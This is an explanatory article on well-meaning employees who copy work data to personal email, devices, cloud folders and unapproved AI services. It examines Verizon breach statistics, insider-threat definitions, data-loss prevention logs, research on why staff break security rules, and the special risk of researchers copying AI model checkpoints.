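# Convenience copying: well-meaning staff who move work data to personal devices, accounts and storage

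## What convenience copying is

Convenience copying happens when staff deliberately move work data somewhere their employer has not approved, in order to get work done and without meaning harm. The usual destinations are a personal email account, a home computer, a portable drive or a private cloud folder. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on records from almost a hundred organizations, gives the typical case of an employee who wants to work from home and emails company data to a personal account. According to the report, the employee had no malicious intent and simply wanted to keep working, but clearly violated the employer's data-handling policies and caused a data breach.

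Verizon uses "incident" for any security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information, and "breach" for an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorized party, not just potential exposure. The employee in the example who emailed the data to themselves presumably had every right to read it, and the report does not identify the unauthorized party. But the data ended up with an outside email provider, in an account the employer cannot inspect, lock or wipe, and Verizon evidently treats that as disclosure. An employer with a narrower definition could log the same email as only a policy violation, so two organizations' breach counts may not be comparable.

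An act is convenience copying when the employee moves the data on purpose, the move breaks a rule, and the aim is to get work done. The acts that people most often confuse with it each lack one of these conditions.

| Act | Does the person mean to move the data there? | Does it break a rule? | Is the aim to get work done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience copying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error | No | Usually | Usually |
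| Malicious theft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approved sharing | Yes | No | Yes |

The Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS), the coding scheme behind Verizon's figures, separates these acts in much the same way. It records what a person did, with categories that include Misuse and Error, separately from why they did it. *Actor Variables*, a page of the VERIS documentation, lists convenience as a motive alongside financial gain, espionage and grudges, and reserves "not applicable" for unintentional actions. Unlike a misaddressed email, a work email deliberately sent home therefore has a recorded motive. Analysts can also select several motives for one case, such as when an employee takes project files home to finish them but also has a job interview in mind.

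Open Risk Manual's *Misuse*, which takes its definition from VERIS, describes misuse as the use of entrusted resources or privileges for a purpose, or in a manner, contrary to what the organization intended, with or without malice. Convenience copiers, unlike thieves, use their access for the right purpose but in the wrong manner. Verizon has not always given such cases much attention. Its 2021 report introduced Privilege Misuse breaches as the work of malicious insiders, although it found a convenience motive in 3% of them (the 2026 figure is 60%).

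### Four test cases

*Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014), a review of phishing cases from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes an employee of a Fortune 500 company who works late on a quarterly forecast. Her spreadsheet holds the company's production, shipping and supplier-pricing forecasts. She attaches it to an email meant for her boss and goes to sleep, and in the morning she finds a thank-you note from a writer at the industry's largest trade magazine. She was trying to finish her work and meant to send the file, but not to the writer, so this is an error. If she had sent it to her own webmail to look over at breakfast, and the company forbade that, it would have been convenience copying, and no reply would have alerted anyone.

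Suppose an employee sets up a nightly backup from her work laptop to a personal drive because she once lost a week's work to a disk failure. She knows the backup includes work files, her employer forbids personal storage, and she is trying to protect her work, so this is convenience copying. But backup programs tend to copy whole folders, and a person who switches one on may be thinking only of family photographs. If it never occurred to her that the backup would include client files, she did not choose to copy them, and the case is an error, though possibly a very large one. Once the security team tells her about the files, leaving the backup running is a choice.

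A file that an employee copies "just in case" before resigning is not a convenience copy, even if the employee has no plans for it and would be offended by the word "theft". The copying is deliberate and against the rules, and it serves no work purpose, because someone about to leave has no further task for this employer that requires a folder of old presentations at home. Whether it is theft cannot be determined from the copy alone, though Verizon reports that financially motivated insiders continue to take data to a new employer or use it to start a competing business. A convenience copy can also lose that status over time. If someone emails a folder home in March to finish a project and still has it when they resign in June, they no longer need it for work.

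Sending a link to a file in company storage is ordinary approved sharing if the link opens only for named colleagues with permission to see the file. Many storage services also offer links that work for anyone who has the address. An employee who knowingly picks that option against policy, because a colleague's login has failed and a deadline is close, has put the data outside the approved place even though the file never left the server. If she believed the link was restricted, she made an error rather than a convenience copy, although the colleague who clicks on it would notice no difference.

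### The CERT definition and other labels

Research on insiders (people with authorized access to an organization's systems or data, such as employees and contractors) already has a category for those who do damage without meaning to. The best-known definition of an "unintentional insider threat" comes from the CERT insider threat team at Carnegie Mellon. It originally described a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or once had permission to use the organization's network, systems or data. Through action or inaction "without malicious intent", this person harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organization's information or information systems, or makes serious future harm substantially more likely. After studying social engineering, in which an outsider tricks staff into giving up information or access, the team added the word "unwittingly"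 before "causes harm". *Unintentional Insider Threats* explains that the change was meant to emphasize that these insiders largely do not know or understand the impact of what they do.

The convenience copier fits this definition badly. People who email files to themselves do so on purpose, so the label "unintentional" is wrong for them, though the text of the definition is somewhat broader. A footnote says that people without malicious intent can cause harm "even if they knowingly break a rule", and gives the example of a guard who does not check badges and lets in someone who sets the building on fire. This suggests that "unwittingly" applies to the harm and not to the act, so the definition would cover a copier who knows the rule but has no idea how easily an outsider could get into the mailbox. It would not cover a copier who understands the risk and accepts it to meet a deadline, because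 that person is neither malicious nor unwitting.

CERT's definition of a *malicious* insider adds to the confusion. *Insider threats in Cyber Security* (Mazzarolo and Jurcut, 2019) reproduces the definition, which covers a person who intentionally exceeded or misused authorized access in a way that negatively affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organization's information. This wording doesn't require an intention to cause harm, so taken literally it would cover an employee who emails a client list home on purpose and then loses control of the account. Yet the CERT team also holds that malicious intent requires an intention to cause harm, so the same employee would not count as malicious.

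*Unintentional Insider Threat* (2014), by Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, sorts 35 incidents into accidental disclosure (49%), malicious code that an outsider got in by deception (17%), lost or discarded paper records (6%) and lost or stolen portable equipment (28%). The sample is small and the researchers call their results preliminary, but none of the four types covers data that someone deliberately took home. If an employee copied files to a laptop and then left it on a train, the case would count as lost equipment, and the decision to copy the files would appear, if at all, among the causes. The paper also treats failure in human performance as a major part of its definition of unintentional insider threat, and discusses causes such as fatigue, stress, poor attention and lack of knowledge. These explain accidentally sending a spreadsheet to a journalist much better than deliberately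 taking one home, because a person who copies work on purpose may be wide awake and paying full attention.

Other classifications divide the non-malicious group further but don't settle where convenience copiers belong. *Our Approach*, from the American non-profit research organization MITRE, distinguishes negligent insiders, who know the risk and do not care, from mistaken insiders, who make genuine errors, and outsmarted insiders, whom an adversary deceives. Convenience copiers know what they are doing, but "do not care" is unfair to someone working late at night. MITRE warns that employees wrongly treated as negligent are more likely to feel helpless and give up on security altogether. An article in Security Magazine does use "negligence" for this conduct, giving the example of an employee who knowingly works around a data security policy to take work home and meet a deadline. *Seven Science-Based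 Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* lists "well-meaning rule breakers" separately from both malicious and negligent insiders.

The closest term in the research literature is "nonmalicious security violation". Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace*, observed that end users often knowingly use information systems in insecure ways and violate security policy without malicious intentions, and that few studies had examined why. They proposed a model of this behavior and tested it with a survey of people at work. Their term emphasizes that the violation is knowing, which the CERT label gets wrong. It is broader than convenience copying because it includes violations that move no files, such as lending a colleague a password. It also rules out malice without specifying a motive, while convenience copying requires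 a particular one, so the departing employee with the "just in case" folder could well be a nonmalicious violator but is not a convenience copier.

In another respect the term is narrower, because it covers only knowing violations, and an employee who has never read the policy does not knowingly violate it by sending a file home. The three conditions for convenience copying still include her if she knows the data is leaving her employer's systems, because only the movement has to be deliberate. Her employer would probably want to treat her more gently than a colleague who had read the policy and ignored it.

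### Weights, checkpoints and data-loss prevention

In most companies the data is a spreadsheet, a customer list or source code, but in an AI laboratory it can be the model. A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learns in training, and a comparatively small amount of code that combines them with an input to produce an output. Anyone with the weights, suitable code and enough computing hardware can run the model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, sometimes with the extra data needed to resume training. Engineers save checkpoints at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of computation, and researchers load them to run tests or to train the model further. Checkpoints are large but ordinary files. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

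A researcher who copies a checkpoint to a personal cloud account on Friday, because the company's computing cluster is full and an experiment is due on Monday, meets the same three conditions as the employee in Verizon's example. The motive is just as innocent, but the mistake is harder to undo. A company can change a leaked password, and a developer can close the account of a customer who abuses a model over the internet, since every request passes through the developer's own servers. A copy of the weights runs on the holder's machines without contacting the laboratory, and deleting the original has no effect on it. The laboratory can ask for the copy to be deleted, or go to court, but it cannot reliably confirm that the holder made no others. Encryption helps only as long as the key stays behind, and a researcher who wants to use the checkpoint over the weekend will need the key as well.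 While the only extra copy is in the researcher's own account, an honest researcher can still delete it, but nobody can recall a copy that a stranger has downloaded.

Employers try to catch such copies with data-loss prevention (DLP), which is software and procedures that detect sensitive data leaving approved places and then log the event, warn the user or block the transfer. The software might respond to an attachment addressed to a webmail account, an upload to a private cloud folder or a large copy to a portable drive. The procedures matter as much, because people have to decide which data is sensitive and which places are approved, and read the alerts. Access control, which determines who can open a file, generally doesn't prevent convenience copying because the staff involved already have access to the file for their work.

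Verizon's report suggests a DLP system, one of the standard controls published by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, as a remedy for errors. A little oddly, its suggestions for Privilege Misuse, the group that contains the convenience cases, instead concern secure configuration, accounts and access rights. Tighter access rights limit how much data any one person could take home, but they would not have stopped the employee in Verizon's example from emailing a file that the job required.

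## How much data leaves this way

Between November 2024 and October 2025, Verizon's contributors recorded 766 breaches in which insiders deliberately misused access that their employers had given them. The known motive was convenience in 60% of these breaches, financial gain in 33%, espionage in 4%, a grudge in 4%, fun in 2% and "other" in 2%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one case can have several motives. The 60% covers only deliberate misuse by insiders, a small part of what Verizon counts, so it does not mean that most leaks come from people trying to finish their work.

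Misuse makes up 3.4% of the 22,625 breaches in the full dataset. (Verizon gives the figure as "just under 4%" in the text and 3% in the cover chart.) If the cases with no recorded motive split the same way as the rest, convenience led to about 460 breaches, or 2% of the total. Errors, such as misaddressed letters and databases left open to the internet, caused 1,750 breaches, almost four times as many. Ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment, appeared in 48% of all breaches. Convenience was the most common recorded motive for deliberate misuse, but it was far from a leading cause of data loss.

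A count of breaches also ignores their size. An employee who emails home a timesheet and one who uploads a model checkpoint to a private cloud folder would each add one to the total. Verizon warns that misuse, though rarer than many people think, can be exceptionally damaging. The 2% is a poor guide to how much attention the problem deserves at an AI laboratory whose most valuable asset fits in a few files.

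### The sample behind the 60%

Verizon calculates each percentage only from cases where the relevant detail is known. The 60% is therefore a share of the misuse breaches with a known motive, and Verizon does not state how many of the 766 had one. It knew the insider's type of job in only 89 of them (12%). Of those insiders, 54% were ordinary end users, and the rest included developers, system administrators and managers. In the previous year's report, Verizon's *2025 DBIR* (Data Breach Investigations Report, 2025), the motive was clear in 103 of 757 misuse breaches (14%).

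Verizon's rule is not to give percentages for samples smaller than 30, so the 2026 motive sample must have had at least 30 cases. Contributors would have labeled 18 breaches as convenience if the sample had 30 cases, and about 460 if they knew the motive in all 766 breaches.

If the sample had 89 cases, the same number as for job types, about 53 would be convenience cases. Allowing only for random variation, the true share would be between 50% and 70% for convenience and between 23% and 43% for financial gain, so convenience would still come first.

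That calculation assumes that the cases with a known motive are typical of the rest, which is doubtful because some motives are easier to discover than others. An employee who emailed a draft home to finish it will usually say so when asked, but a careful thief will say the same thing or nothing at all. If none of the 677 breaches with no known motive involved convenience, its true share of misuse would be 7%, and if all of them did, it would be 95%. Neither extreme is likely, but the 60% is much less reliable than a percentage from a random sample.

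### From 2% to 60% in one year

Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), two editions earlier, did not list convenience among the motives for misuse, and the 2025 edition put it at 2%.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Nov 2022–Oct 2023 | Nov 2023–Oct 2024 | Nov 2024–Oct 2025 |
| Misuse incidents | 897 | 825 | 1,141 |
| Misuse breaches | 854 | 757 | 766 |
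| Convenience | Not listed | 2% | 60% |
| Financial gain | 88% | 89% | 33% |
| Espionage | 46% | 10% | 4% |
| Grudge | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Breaches with a known motive | Not given | 103 | Not given |

If these percentages held for all misuse breaches, convenience cases rose from about 15 to about 460 in a year, while financially motivated cases fell from about 670 to about 250. Staff are unlikely to have changed their habits so quickly. The 2% is also only about two breaches out of 103, so a few more records of people taking work home would have raised it considerably. More likely, the 2026 cases came from different sources, or contributors described them differently.

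Other details in the 2026 edition support the same conclusion. Outside business partners were involved in 10% of misuse breaches in Verizon's 2025 edition but are missing from the 2026 list of actors. Misuse incidents without a confirmed disclosure of data rose from 68 to 375. Bank data has dropped off the list of leading types of compromised data, and "Secrets" has joined it at 27%. Verizon attributes some of the recent decline in misuse as a share of breaches to changes in its contributor base and in how well contributors can detect and report malicious insiders. It does not offer this explanation for the change in motives, saying only that it will watch whether convenience-related breaches become a trend.

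That share fell mostly because the rest of the dataset grew. Misuse dropped from 6.2% of breaches in the 2025 edition to 3.4% in 2026, although the number of misuse breaches rose by nine, because the total nearly doubled, from 12,195 to 22,625. Verizon had added contributors and collected more data in bulk about large extortion and espionage campaigns and ransomware groups. The 460 convenience breaches were 2% of the 2026 total but would have been almost 4% of the previous year's. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also gives 12,195 for the 2025 edition, drawn from 139 countries, whereas the 2026 edition covers 145.

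Verizon's figures can change a lot when new contributors join. Its 2024 edition reported about five times as many breaches caused by errors as the year before, and these made up 25% of all breaches. Verizon acknowledged that new contributors, especially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, were a large part of the reason, because of the type of agency they were and the region's reporting rules. The share then fell to 12% in the 2025 edition and 8% in 2026. Verizon wrote that the 2025 decrease probably came from a change in its partners and was "not a miraculous lack of people making mistakes". The convenience figure could fall back in the same way in the next edition.

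The motive labels have also changed. In the 2024 edition, financial gain and espionage add up to 134%, so at least a third of the cases must have carried both labels. In that edition, Verizon applied the espionage label to employees who took data to a direct competitor or used it to start a competing company. In the 2026 edition, Verizon describes such insiders as financially motivated. The fall in espionage from 46% to 4% may therefore be due more to how contributors classify a departing salesperson who takes a customer list than to any change in what salespeople do.

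Convenience is missing from the 2024 misuse list, although Verizon had used the label in its 2021 edition and included it in 2024 among the possible motives in breaches involving lost and stolen equipment. Either contributors saw very few such cases or they did not think of them as misuse breaches. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the 2024 edition discussed misuse almost entirely as theft by disloyal employees. A year later, Verizon described the people responsible more broadly, including those who break a known company policy by using an unauthorized workaround.

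The 2026 figure may well be the accurate one, with earlier editions having missed the ordinary rule-breakers, since far more people work to deadlines than plan to sell a customer list. But one large new contributor that labels most self-addressed email as convenience would produce the same jump, even if the other contributors saw no change. The published figures are not enough to tell these two explanations apart. Convenience led in 2026, but the earlier years don't support calling it a growing problem or predicting that it will lead again.

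### Copies that nobody counts as breaches

Most convenience copies probably never enter Verizon's dataset. Verizon says its cases come from its own investigators and from contributors that include law enforcement agencies, forensic firms, law firms, cyber insurers and industry groups that share security information. Employers turn to most of these organizations when something serious has happened. An employer that finds a work spreadsheet in an analyst's personal webmail is more likely to ask the analyst to delete it, and perhaps to speak to the analyst's manager.

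Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the 2026 edition, explains that a case can appear there only if the attack succeeds, someone notices it, it meets the criteria for inclusion, and the information is available to a contributor. He warns readers not to mistake a share of recorded breaches for the probability of having a breach. Verizon does not claim that its findings represent all breaches in all organizations, and says that many breaches go unreported or remain unknown to the victim.

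A convenience copy can go uncounted at any of these steps after the first. The employee emails the file at a normal time of day from a work account that is allowed to open it, so there may be nothing unusual to notice. Verizon says insider breaches in general are hard to detect as they happen because insiders use access they legitimately have. If the security team notices the email, it may log it as only a policy violation. Even if the team accepts that there was a breach, the company may have no duty to tell anyone outside.

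The last of these decisions depends heavily on the data. Breach notification laws mainly protect personal information. In the 2026 edition, 60% of misuse breaches and 98% of error breaches involved personal data. Sectors with strict reporting duties also supply many of the error cases. In 2024 Verizon called it understandable, "given reporting requirements", that healthcare and public administration came first. An AI laboratory that loses control of source code or a checkpoint may have commercial and security reasons to tell the authorities, but a law written for patient records often won't require it.

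Insiders took part in 19% of healthcare breaches and 22% of education breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, but in only 3% in professional, scientific and technical services, the sector that covers commercial research firms. The figure was 11% in the information sector, which includes software publishers. Verizon cautions that reporting requirements, outside scrutiny and sample size all affect how an industry appears, so the 3% would be weak evidence that researchers handle data more carefully than nurses do.

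Some breaches that start with a convenience copy may also be recorded as losses, now the third most common type of error in Verizon's data. In healthcare, losses often involve unencrypted devices and portable media, the kind of equipment people use to carry work home. The person recording a loss may never ask whether the files should have been on the device. Verizon introduces its chapter on errors by complaining about people who act "in the name of expediency (or convenience)" and cause a breach.

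A similar problem arises when a criminal breaks into an employee's personal email account and finds company files there. The obvious way to record this is as a criminal using a stolen password. VERIS also allows a contributor to record the employee's misuse, but only a contributor who knows how the files got into the account can do so. The figure of 460 may be too high, because the motive split may not apply to every misuse breach, so it isn't a safe lower limit. It also leaves out an unknown number of cases that contributors filed as something else or never saw.

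### What data-loss prevention logs record

Verizon also analyzes logs from data-loss prevention software, which include many actions that never become breaches. The 2026 edition uses 4,280,149 events in which the software detected non-malicious insiders sending data to untrusted destinations, or about 5,600 for every misuse breach. The events and breaches come from different sources, so the ratio is only a rough indication of how much more activity monitoring software picks up than incident investigators do.

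The fastest-growing destinations that Verizon discusses are AI services that the employer has not authorized, which it calls "Shadow AI". These are now the third most common destination in the logs, and their share has quadrupled in a year. Employees most often sent them source code, by a large margin, followed by images and other types of structured data. This ranking comes from 858,440 events aimed at generative AI tools. If those events are a subset of the 4.28 million, AI services received roughly a fifth of the total, but the share is approximate because Verizon says that it tries to weight such data so that each organization counts equally.

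Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of events, but it is not entirely clear which events. Verizon describes them as "DLP events" in the full report and "DLP policy violations" in its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). Read literally, either phrase could mean all 4.28 million events, which would give about 137,000 uploads of research material. But both documents illustrate the finding with a chart of data types sent to AI tools, so the figure is probably 3.2% of the 858,440 AI events, or about 27,000. That is still a large number for material that can include unpublished findings and product designs.

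Verizon reports that 45% of employees use AI services on their work devices at least once every 15 days, up from 15% the year before. Of the people using these services, 67% did so through non-corporate accounts, down from 72%. If both sets of figures describe the same group of users, the share of all employees who use AI at work through a non-corporate account rose from about 11% to about 30%.

An employee with a personal chatbot account may use it only to ask for recipes, without copying any work data into it. An employee who pastes a confidential function into the chatbot to find a bug, knowing that the company has forbidden it, meets all three conditions for convenience copying. People who install AI browser extensions do not always meet them. According to Verizon, more than 15% of users in the average company had installed unauthorized AI extensions, and a main function of these extensions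 is often to collect and keep information about the pages a person visits. Like the employee whose backup program copied client files, a person who installs one to summarize news articles may not have considered that it could also collect information from the company's internal pages.

In these figures, "non-malicious" covers both deliberate copies and slips, which Verizon does not separate. Verizon also presents the figures without explaining how anyone judged that 4.28 million acts were free of malice. Software can recognize a file and its destination, but the person's purpose usually has to be inferred. Some of these events may be thefts that looked like ordinary work, and many are probably accidents. The logs therefore do not confirm the 60%, although both sets of figures seem to show that harmless intentions are common.

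The number of events is also a poor measure of how many people copy data. One engineer who pastes code into a chatbot every afternoon can generate hundreds of events in a year, and Verizon's contributors have reported for years that a small group of employees often accounts for many of the policy violations. An event also may not mean that data left, because DLP software can record blocked attempts as well as allowed ones, and Verizon gives no breakdown. Verizon also doesn't state how many employers or employees the logs cover, so nobody can work out what percentage of employees copy data in a typical month.

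The logs also undercount, because they cover only employers that have installed monitoring software, and only the routes it tracks. They would normally miss a phone photograph of a screen or a file that an employee moved through an unmonitored server. Verizon notes that its datasets of this type are usually much larger than its breach data but come from fewer sources. The customers of a few vendors may differ from other employers, perhaps because they have stricter rules and so more violations to record, or because they have already lost data.

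Both sets of figures involve commercial interests. Verizon publishes the report and sells security services to the kind of organization that reads it. Its research partners for the 2026 edition include security vendors such as Tenable, Qualys and DTEX. Such companies gain when their customers worry about their staff, but Verizon plays the threat down here, calling misuse "a relatively minor player" and noting that employees are much more likely to lose something or make a mistake than to abuse their access on purpose. The greater weakness is that outsiders cannot check the underlying records, because Verizon anonymizes them before analyzing them.

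None of these figures measures how often people copy model weights. A checkpoint is far too large to paste into a chatbot, and in its discussion of AI services Verizon singles out code, images, structured data and research documents. The figures are relevant to a laboratory's source code and unpublished results, but have little bearing on its models. To learn how often its own staff copy checkpoints, a laboratory would need to log who read each one and where it went, then count people rather than alerts and divide by the number who had access. Even then, the result would miss copies made by routes the laboratory doesn't monitor.

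## Why staff copy work to personal devices and accounts

Staff usually make convenience copies because the approved tools make an ordinary task slow or impossible. Suppose an analyst has to finish a presentation at home by the next morning. The file is 500 megabytes and the company's remote connection carries about 10 megabits a second, so opening or saving the file takes nearly seven minutes each time. If she opens or saves it ten times that evening, she will wait more than an hour. Copying the file once to her own laptop avoids most of that wait.

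Staff also copy work to get around other obstacles. An employee whose storage quota is full cannot save a second version on the company's server but has room in a private cloud folder. When the email system rejects a large attachment, an employee is tempted to use a file-transfer website. An employee on a deadline cannot wait for the help desk. The employee is certain to bear the delay that evening, while the security risk is small, distant and mostly the employer's.

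Once the analyst has sent the presentation, she gains nothing by deleting her copy, and it might be useful if her manager asks for changes. Nobody else knows it exists, so nobody reminds her to delete it. Staff have a stronger reason to keep copies of very large files. A 140-gigabyte checkpoint takes more than three hours to download at 100 megabits a second, and a researcher who has waited that long once will not want to do it again.

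Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, documented several of these steps at a large multinational company. They analyzed interviews with 118 of its employees in the United States and Britain. Twelve kept local copies of working files because of trouble with the company's VPN (virtual private network, an encrypted connection to an employer's systems). One explained that the network was slow and the files were large, so staff moved them to their laptops and moved them back at the end of the day. The laptops may have belonged to the company, which would make the copies less serious, but the reasoning is the same as the analyst's.

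Another employee, who had no encrypted memory stick, used an unencrypted one and then deleted the file from it, admitting that this was imperfect but quicker than following the policy. Kirlappos and colleagues give this habit as an example of a false sense of security. Ordinary deletion often leaves a file's contents recoverable until other data overwrites them.

All 118 employees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 described active steps to protect it. The researchers use the term "shadow security" for the safeguards that staff invent when they think they cannot follow the official ones. Security measures had kept 53 participants from doing their main task, and 43 had responded with unapproved practices, such as changing a file's extension to get it past a filter.

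The counts come from volunteers at one company who answered a newsletter and received about $40. The interviewers did not press anyone to admit breaking rules, so the true numbers at that company could well be higher.

Workarounds also spread through teams. In the same interviews, 57 people said they picked up security messages by talking to their manager or colleagues, yet the three managers who took part had received no security training. Binghamton University's *Some employees more likely to adhere to information security policies than others* reports that subcultures within an organization influence whether employees violate its policies. Tanium's *Why workers violate cybersecurity policies* describes a hospital team whose old system took up to five minutes to log on. The first person to arrive on a shift logged in for everyone, and the last to leave logged out. The team copied no files,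 but it also gave up security to save time, and a newcomer would have learned this as the normal way to work.

Employees can report the obstacle instead of working around it, but eight people in the study by Kirlappos and colleagues felt their reports went unnoticed, including one who had complained about memory sticks. If the employer does not fix the slow connection or raise the quota, the workaround remains just as useful.

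### The compliance budget

The best-known account of this behavior is *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008). The researchers asked 17 employees of two major commercial organizations why they did or did not comply with security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits that employees expected for themselves and perceived for the organization. The researchers proposed that each person has a limited budget for compliance. People put up with security measures up to a point, after which their compliance wanes. The researchers argue that an organization should manage this budget like a financial one and direct it to where compliance matters most.

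The burden of following security rules includes more than time. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that draws on this work, lists physical and mental effort, failed attempts, delays and having to start again. According to the slides, the burden a user perceives matters more than the measurable burden, and it accumulates over tasks. An engineer might change an expired password in the morning, log in again after each dropped connection and fill in a form to share a chart that is already public. If another rule then keeps her from finishing an experiment at six in the evening, she is likely to break that one, even if it protects a model checkpoint and is the most sensible rule of the day.

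Staff can also stay within the rules by doing less. The same slides list the longer-term effects on a business: people not answering email from home, not taking a company laptop, not collaborating with other organizations, or leaving altogether. So an employer that sees few violations may have workable rules, or its staff may have stopped trying to do certain kinds of work.

The budget is a useful way to think about the problem, but 17 interviews are weak evidence for it, and it has no unit of measurement. Any violation can also be explained afterwards by saying that the person's budget had run out. The interviews fit a simpler theory too, that people judge each rule separately and break the ones that take the most effort. If all rules draw on one budget, a morning of password trouble should make someone more likely to copy a file that evening, but if people judge each rule separately, it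 should make no difference.

*By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), a Bentham's Gaze post about research at University College London, offers another explanation. Employees have limited time and knowledge, so they rely on rules of thumb and settle for a choice that seems good enough. On this view, the analyst with the slow connection took the first option that looked safe, rather than running out of patience. The remedy would then be to make a better option easy to find as well as to cut the number of rules. According to the post, security advice rarely, if ever, appears alongside the alternatives, including staff's own workarounds.

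### Two weeks of daily reports

Posey and Shoss (2022), in *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, asked more than 330 remote employees from a wide range of industries to report their stress and adherence to security policies each day for ten workdays. Daily reports rely less on memory than a single questionnaire, and they let researchers compare the same person's good and bad days.

Over the ten days, 67% of participants failed at least once to follow the policies fully, and the average rate was one failure in every 20 job tasks. Some participants probably broke rules often while others hardly ever did. If everyone had the same 1-in-20 chance of failing on each task, a third of them would have had no failures only if they did about 22 tasks each, or roughly two a day. Most people do more than that.

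Participants who had knowingly broken a rule most often said they did so "to better accomplish tasks for my job", to get something they needed, or to help others get their work done. These three reasons accounted for 85% of the cases, while a wish to cause harm accounted for 3%. Around 18% of violations were attempts to help a coworker, a motive that is easy to overlook because the person who breaks the rule may not be the one with the deadline.

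The 85% covers violations of all kinds of security policy, so it does not mean that 85% of file copies are innocent. It also includes only violations that people were willing to admit, and those who meant harm had the most reason to keep quiet or give a better motive. Posey and Shoss acknowledge that self-reports could not capture violations people did not know they had committed. Verizon's 60% for convenience covers only misuse that ended in a confirmed breach. Because the two percentages measure such different events, neither can be used to confirm the other.

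The participants were substantially more likely to knowingly break a rule on days when they felt more stress. Sources of stress included family demands, fears about job security, and the security policies themselves, when people worried that following them would take up time, hinder their work or leave them feeling constantly watched.

A fuller statistical analysis of diaries from 333 home workers supports this only in part. When security demands competed with a person's work more than usual, violations rose afterwards, as the compliance budget would predict. However, the diaries do not show whether people broke the rule that had annoyed them or a different one, so this finding does not settle whether they have one budget for all security rules. The effect of worries about monitoring was only marginally significant. Conflict between family and work was associated with more violations in the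 main analysis, but with fewer when the researchers used a different statistical model.

Before the diary study, the research team interviewed 36 people, recruited through social media, who had moved to home working because of the pandemic. University of Central Florida's *Exploring the Cyber Behaviors of Temporary Work-From-Home (TWFH) Employees* reports that the vast majority said they followed their employer's policies 100% of the time. The interviewees and the diary keepers were separate samples, so some of the difference between their answers may be real. But people probably describe themselves more favorably in a general interview than in a report on the day that has just ended.

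### Is remote work the cause?

Home working can create the obstacles that lead to copying. The University of Central Florida interviewees mentioned extra steps, such as the VPN, that they did not need in the office. One said technical help was quicker when the IT department was in the same building, and another said the children had been using the work computer. Fourteen of the 36 worked for employers that wrote a home-working security policy only in response to the pandemic.

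Other interviewees had the opposite experience. One found it easier to protect information in a home office, and another said they could turn on the VPN and forget about it. Fifteen felt more productive at home and 11 felt less productive. If copying depends on how hard it is to finish a task by approved means, home working could increase or reduce it, depending on the person and the employer.

The behavior also predates the pandemic. By 2014, the employees Kirlappos and colleagues studied were keeping local copies because of VPN trouble. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also identified a perceived conflict between security and productive work. John D'Arcy, who studied how employees' compliance varies from day to day, advised employers in *Cranky employees violate cybersecurity policies* (2018) to avoid policies so restrictive that they put people in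 bad moods.

During the pandemic, the security vendor Forcepoint polled 2,000 office workers in Germany and Britain. According to Vumetric's *Employee Lockdown Stress May Spark Cybersecurity Risk* (2021), 67% of those under 30 said they used "shadow IT", meaning technology their employer has not approved, to do certain tasks more easily, compared with 27% of older workers. Without figures for the same workers before lockdown, we can't tell whether working from home changed these rates.

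The largest survey, by the vendor CyberArk, covered more than 14,000 employees in six countries. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Survey indicates that a large share of employees circumvent company cyber policies*, summarizes it as showing that a majority "may sidestep" security policies to be more productive, including policies on workplace AI. The phrase leaves it unclear how many had done so and how many were only willing to.

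| Source | Period | Sample | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautement and colleagues | Before the pandemic | 17 employees at two organizations | Interviews |
| Kirlappos and colleagues | Before | 118 employees at one company | Interviews |
| Posey and Shoss | During | More than 330 remote employees | Daily self-reports of behavior |
| Vumetric, on Forcepoint's poll | During | 2,000 office workers in two countries | Survey of reported habits |
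| Hogan Lovells, on CyberArk's survey | After | More than 14,000 employees in six countries | Survey; habits and willingness hard to separate |

None of this evidence comes from computer records made at the time, and none of it compares people working at home with similar people in an office. Posey and Shoss studied only remote employees, so their 67% figure might have been just as high among office staff. The evidence does show that slow or blocked tools lead people to make copies, and remote work can make tools slower. It is reasonable to assume that remote work increases convenience copying overall, but these studies do not show that it does.

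Employers could use their own records to test whether working from home affects how often staff copy work to personal devices and accounts. A company with data loss prevention (DLP) logs from before and after its staff went home could compare the two periods, and one with hybrid staff could compare home days with office days. Both comparisons could be skewed, because people may save particular kinds of work for home and monitoring software may detect less when a laptop is off the company network.

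### From a personal device to a breach

A copy on a personal laptop does little harm as long as nobody else gets into the machine. But the employer does not know the copy is there and usually cannot install updates, check for malicious software or wipe the disk, so the file's safety depends on whatever else the household does with the computer.

One risk of using personal devices for work is infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved passwords and other login data from an infected computer and send them to criminals. For its 2025 report, Verizon analyzed logs of data stolen by these programs. Of the compromised systems, 30% had enterprise licenses, which suggests they were company machines. Among the systems whose stolen data included corporate logins, 46% were "non-managed", which Verizon equates with personal devices.

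The 46% figure shows that criminals regularly obtain work logins from machines that the employer does not control. It counts logins, not files, but a program that can read saved passwords can often read the documents on the same disk. The figure does not show that nearly half of breaches start on home computers, or that a personal machine is more likely to be infected than a company one. If employees entered 46% of all corporate logins on personal devices, equal risk would produce the same figure, and nobody knows that share. Some of the employees whose logins were obtained may also have had permission to sign in from home.

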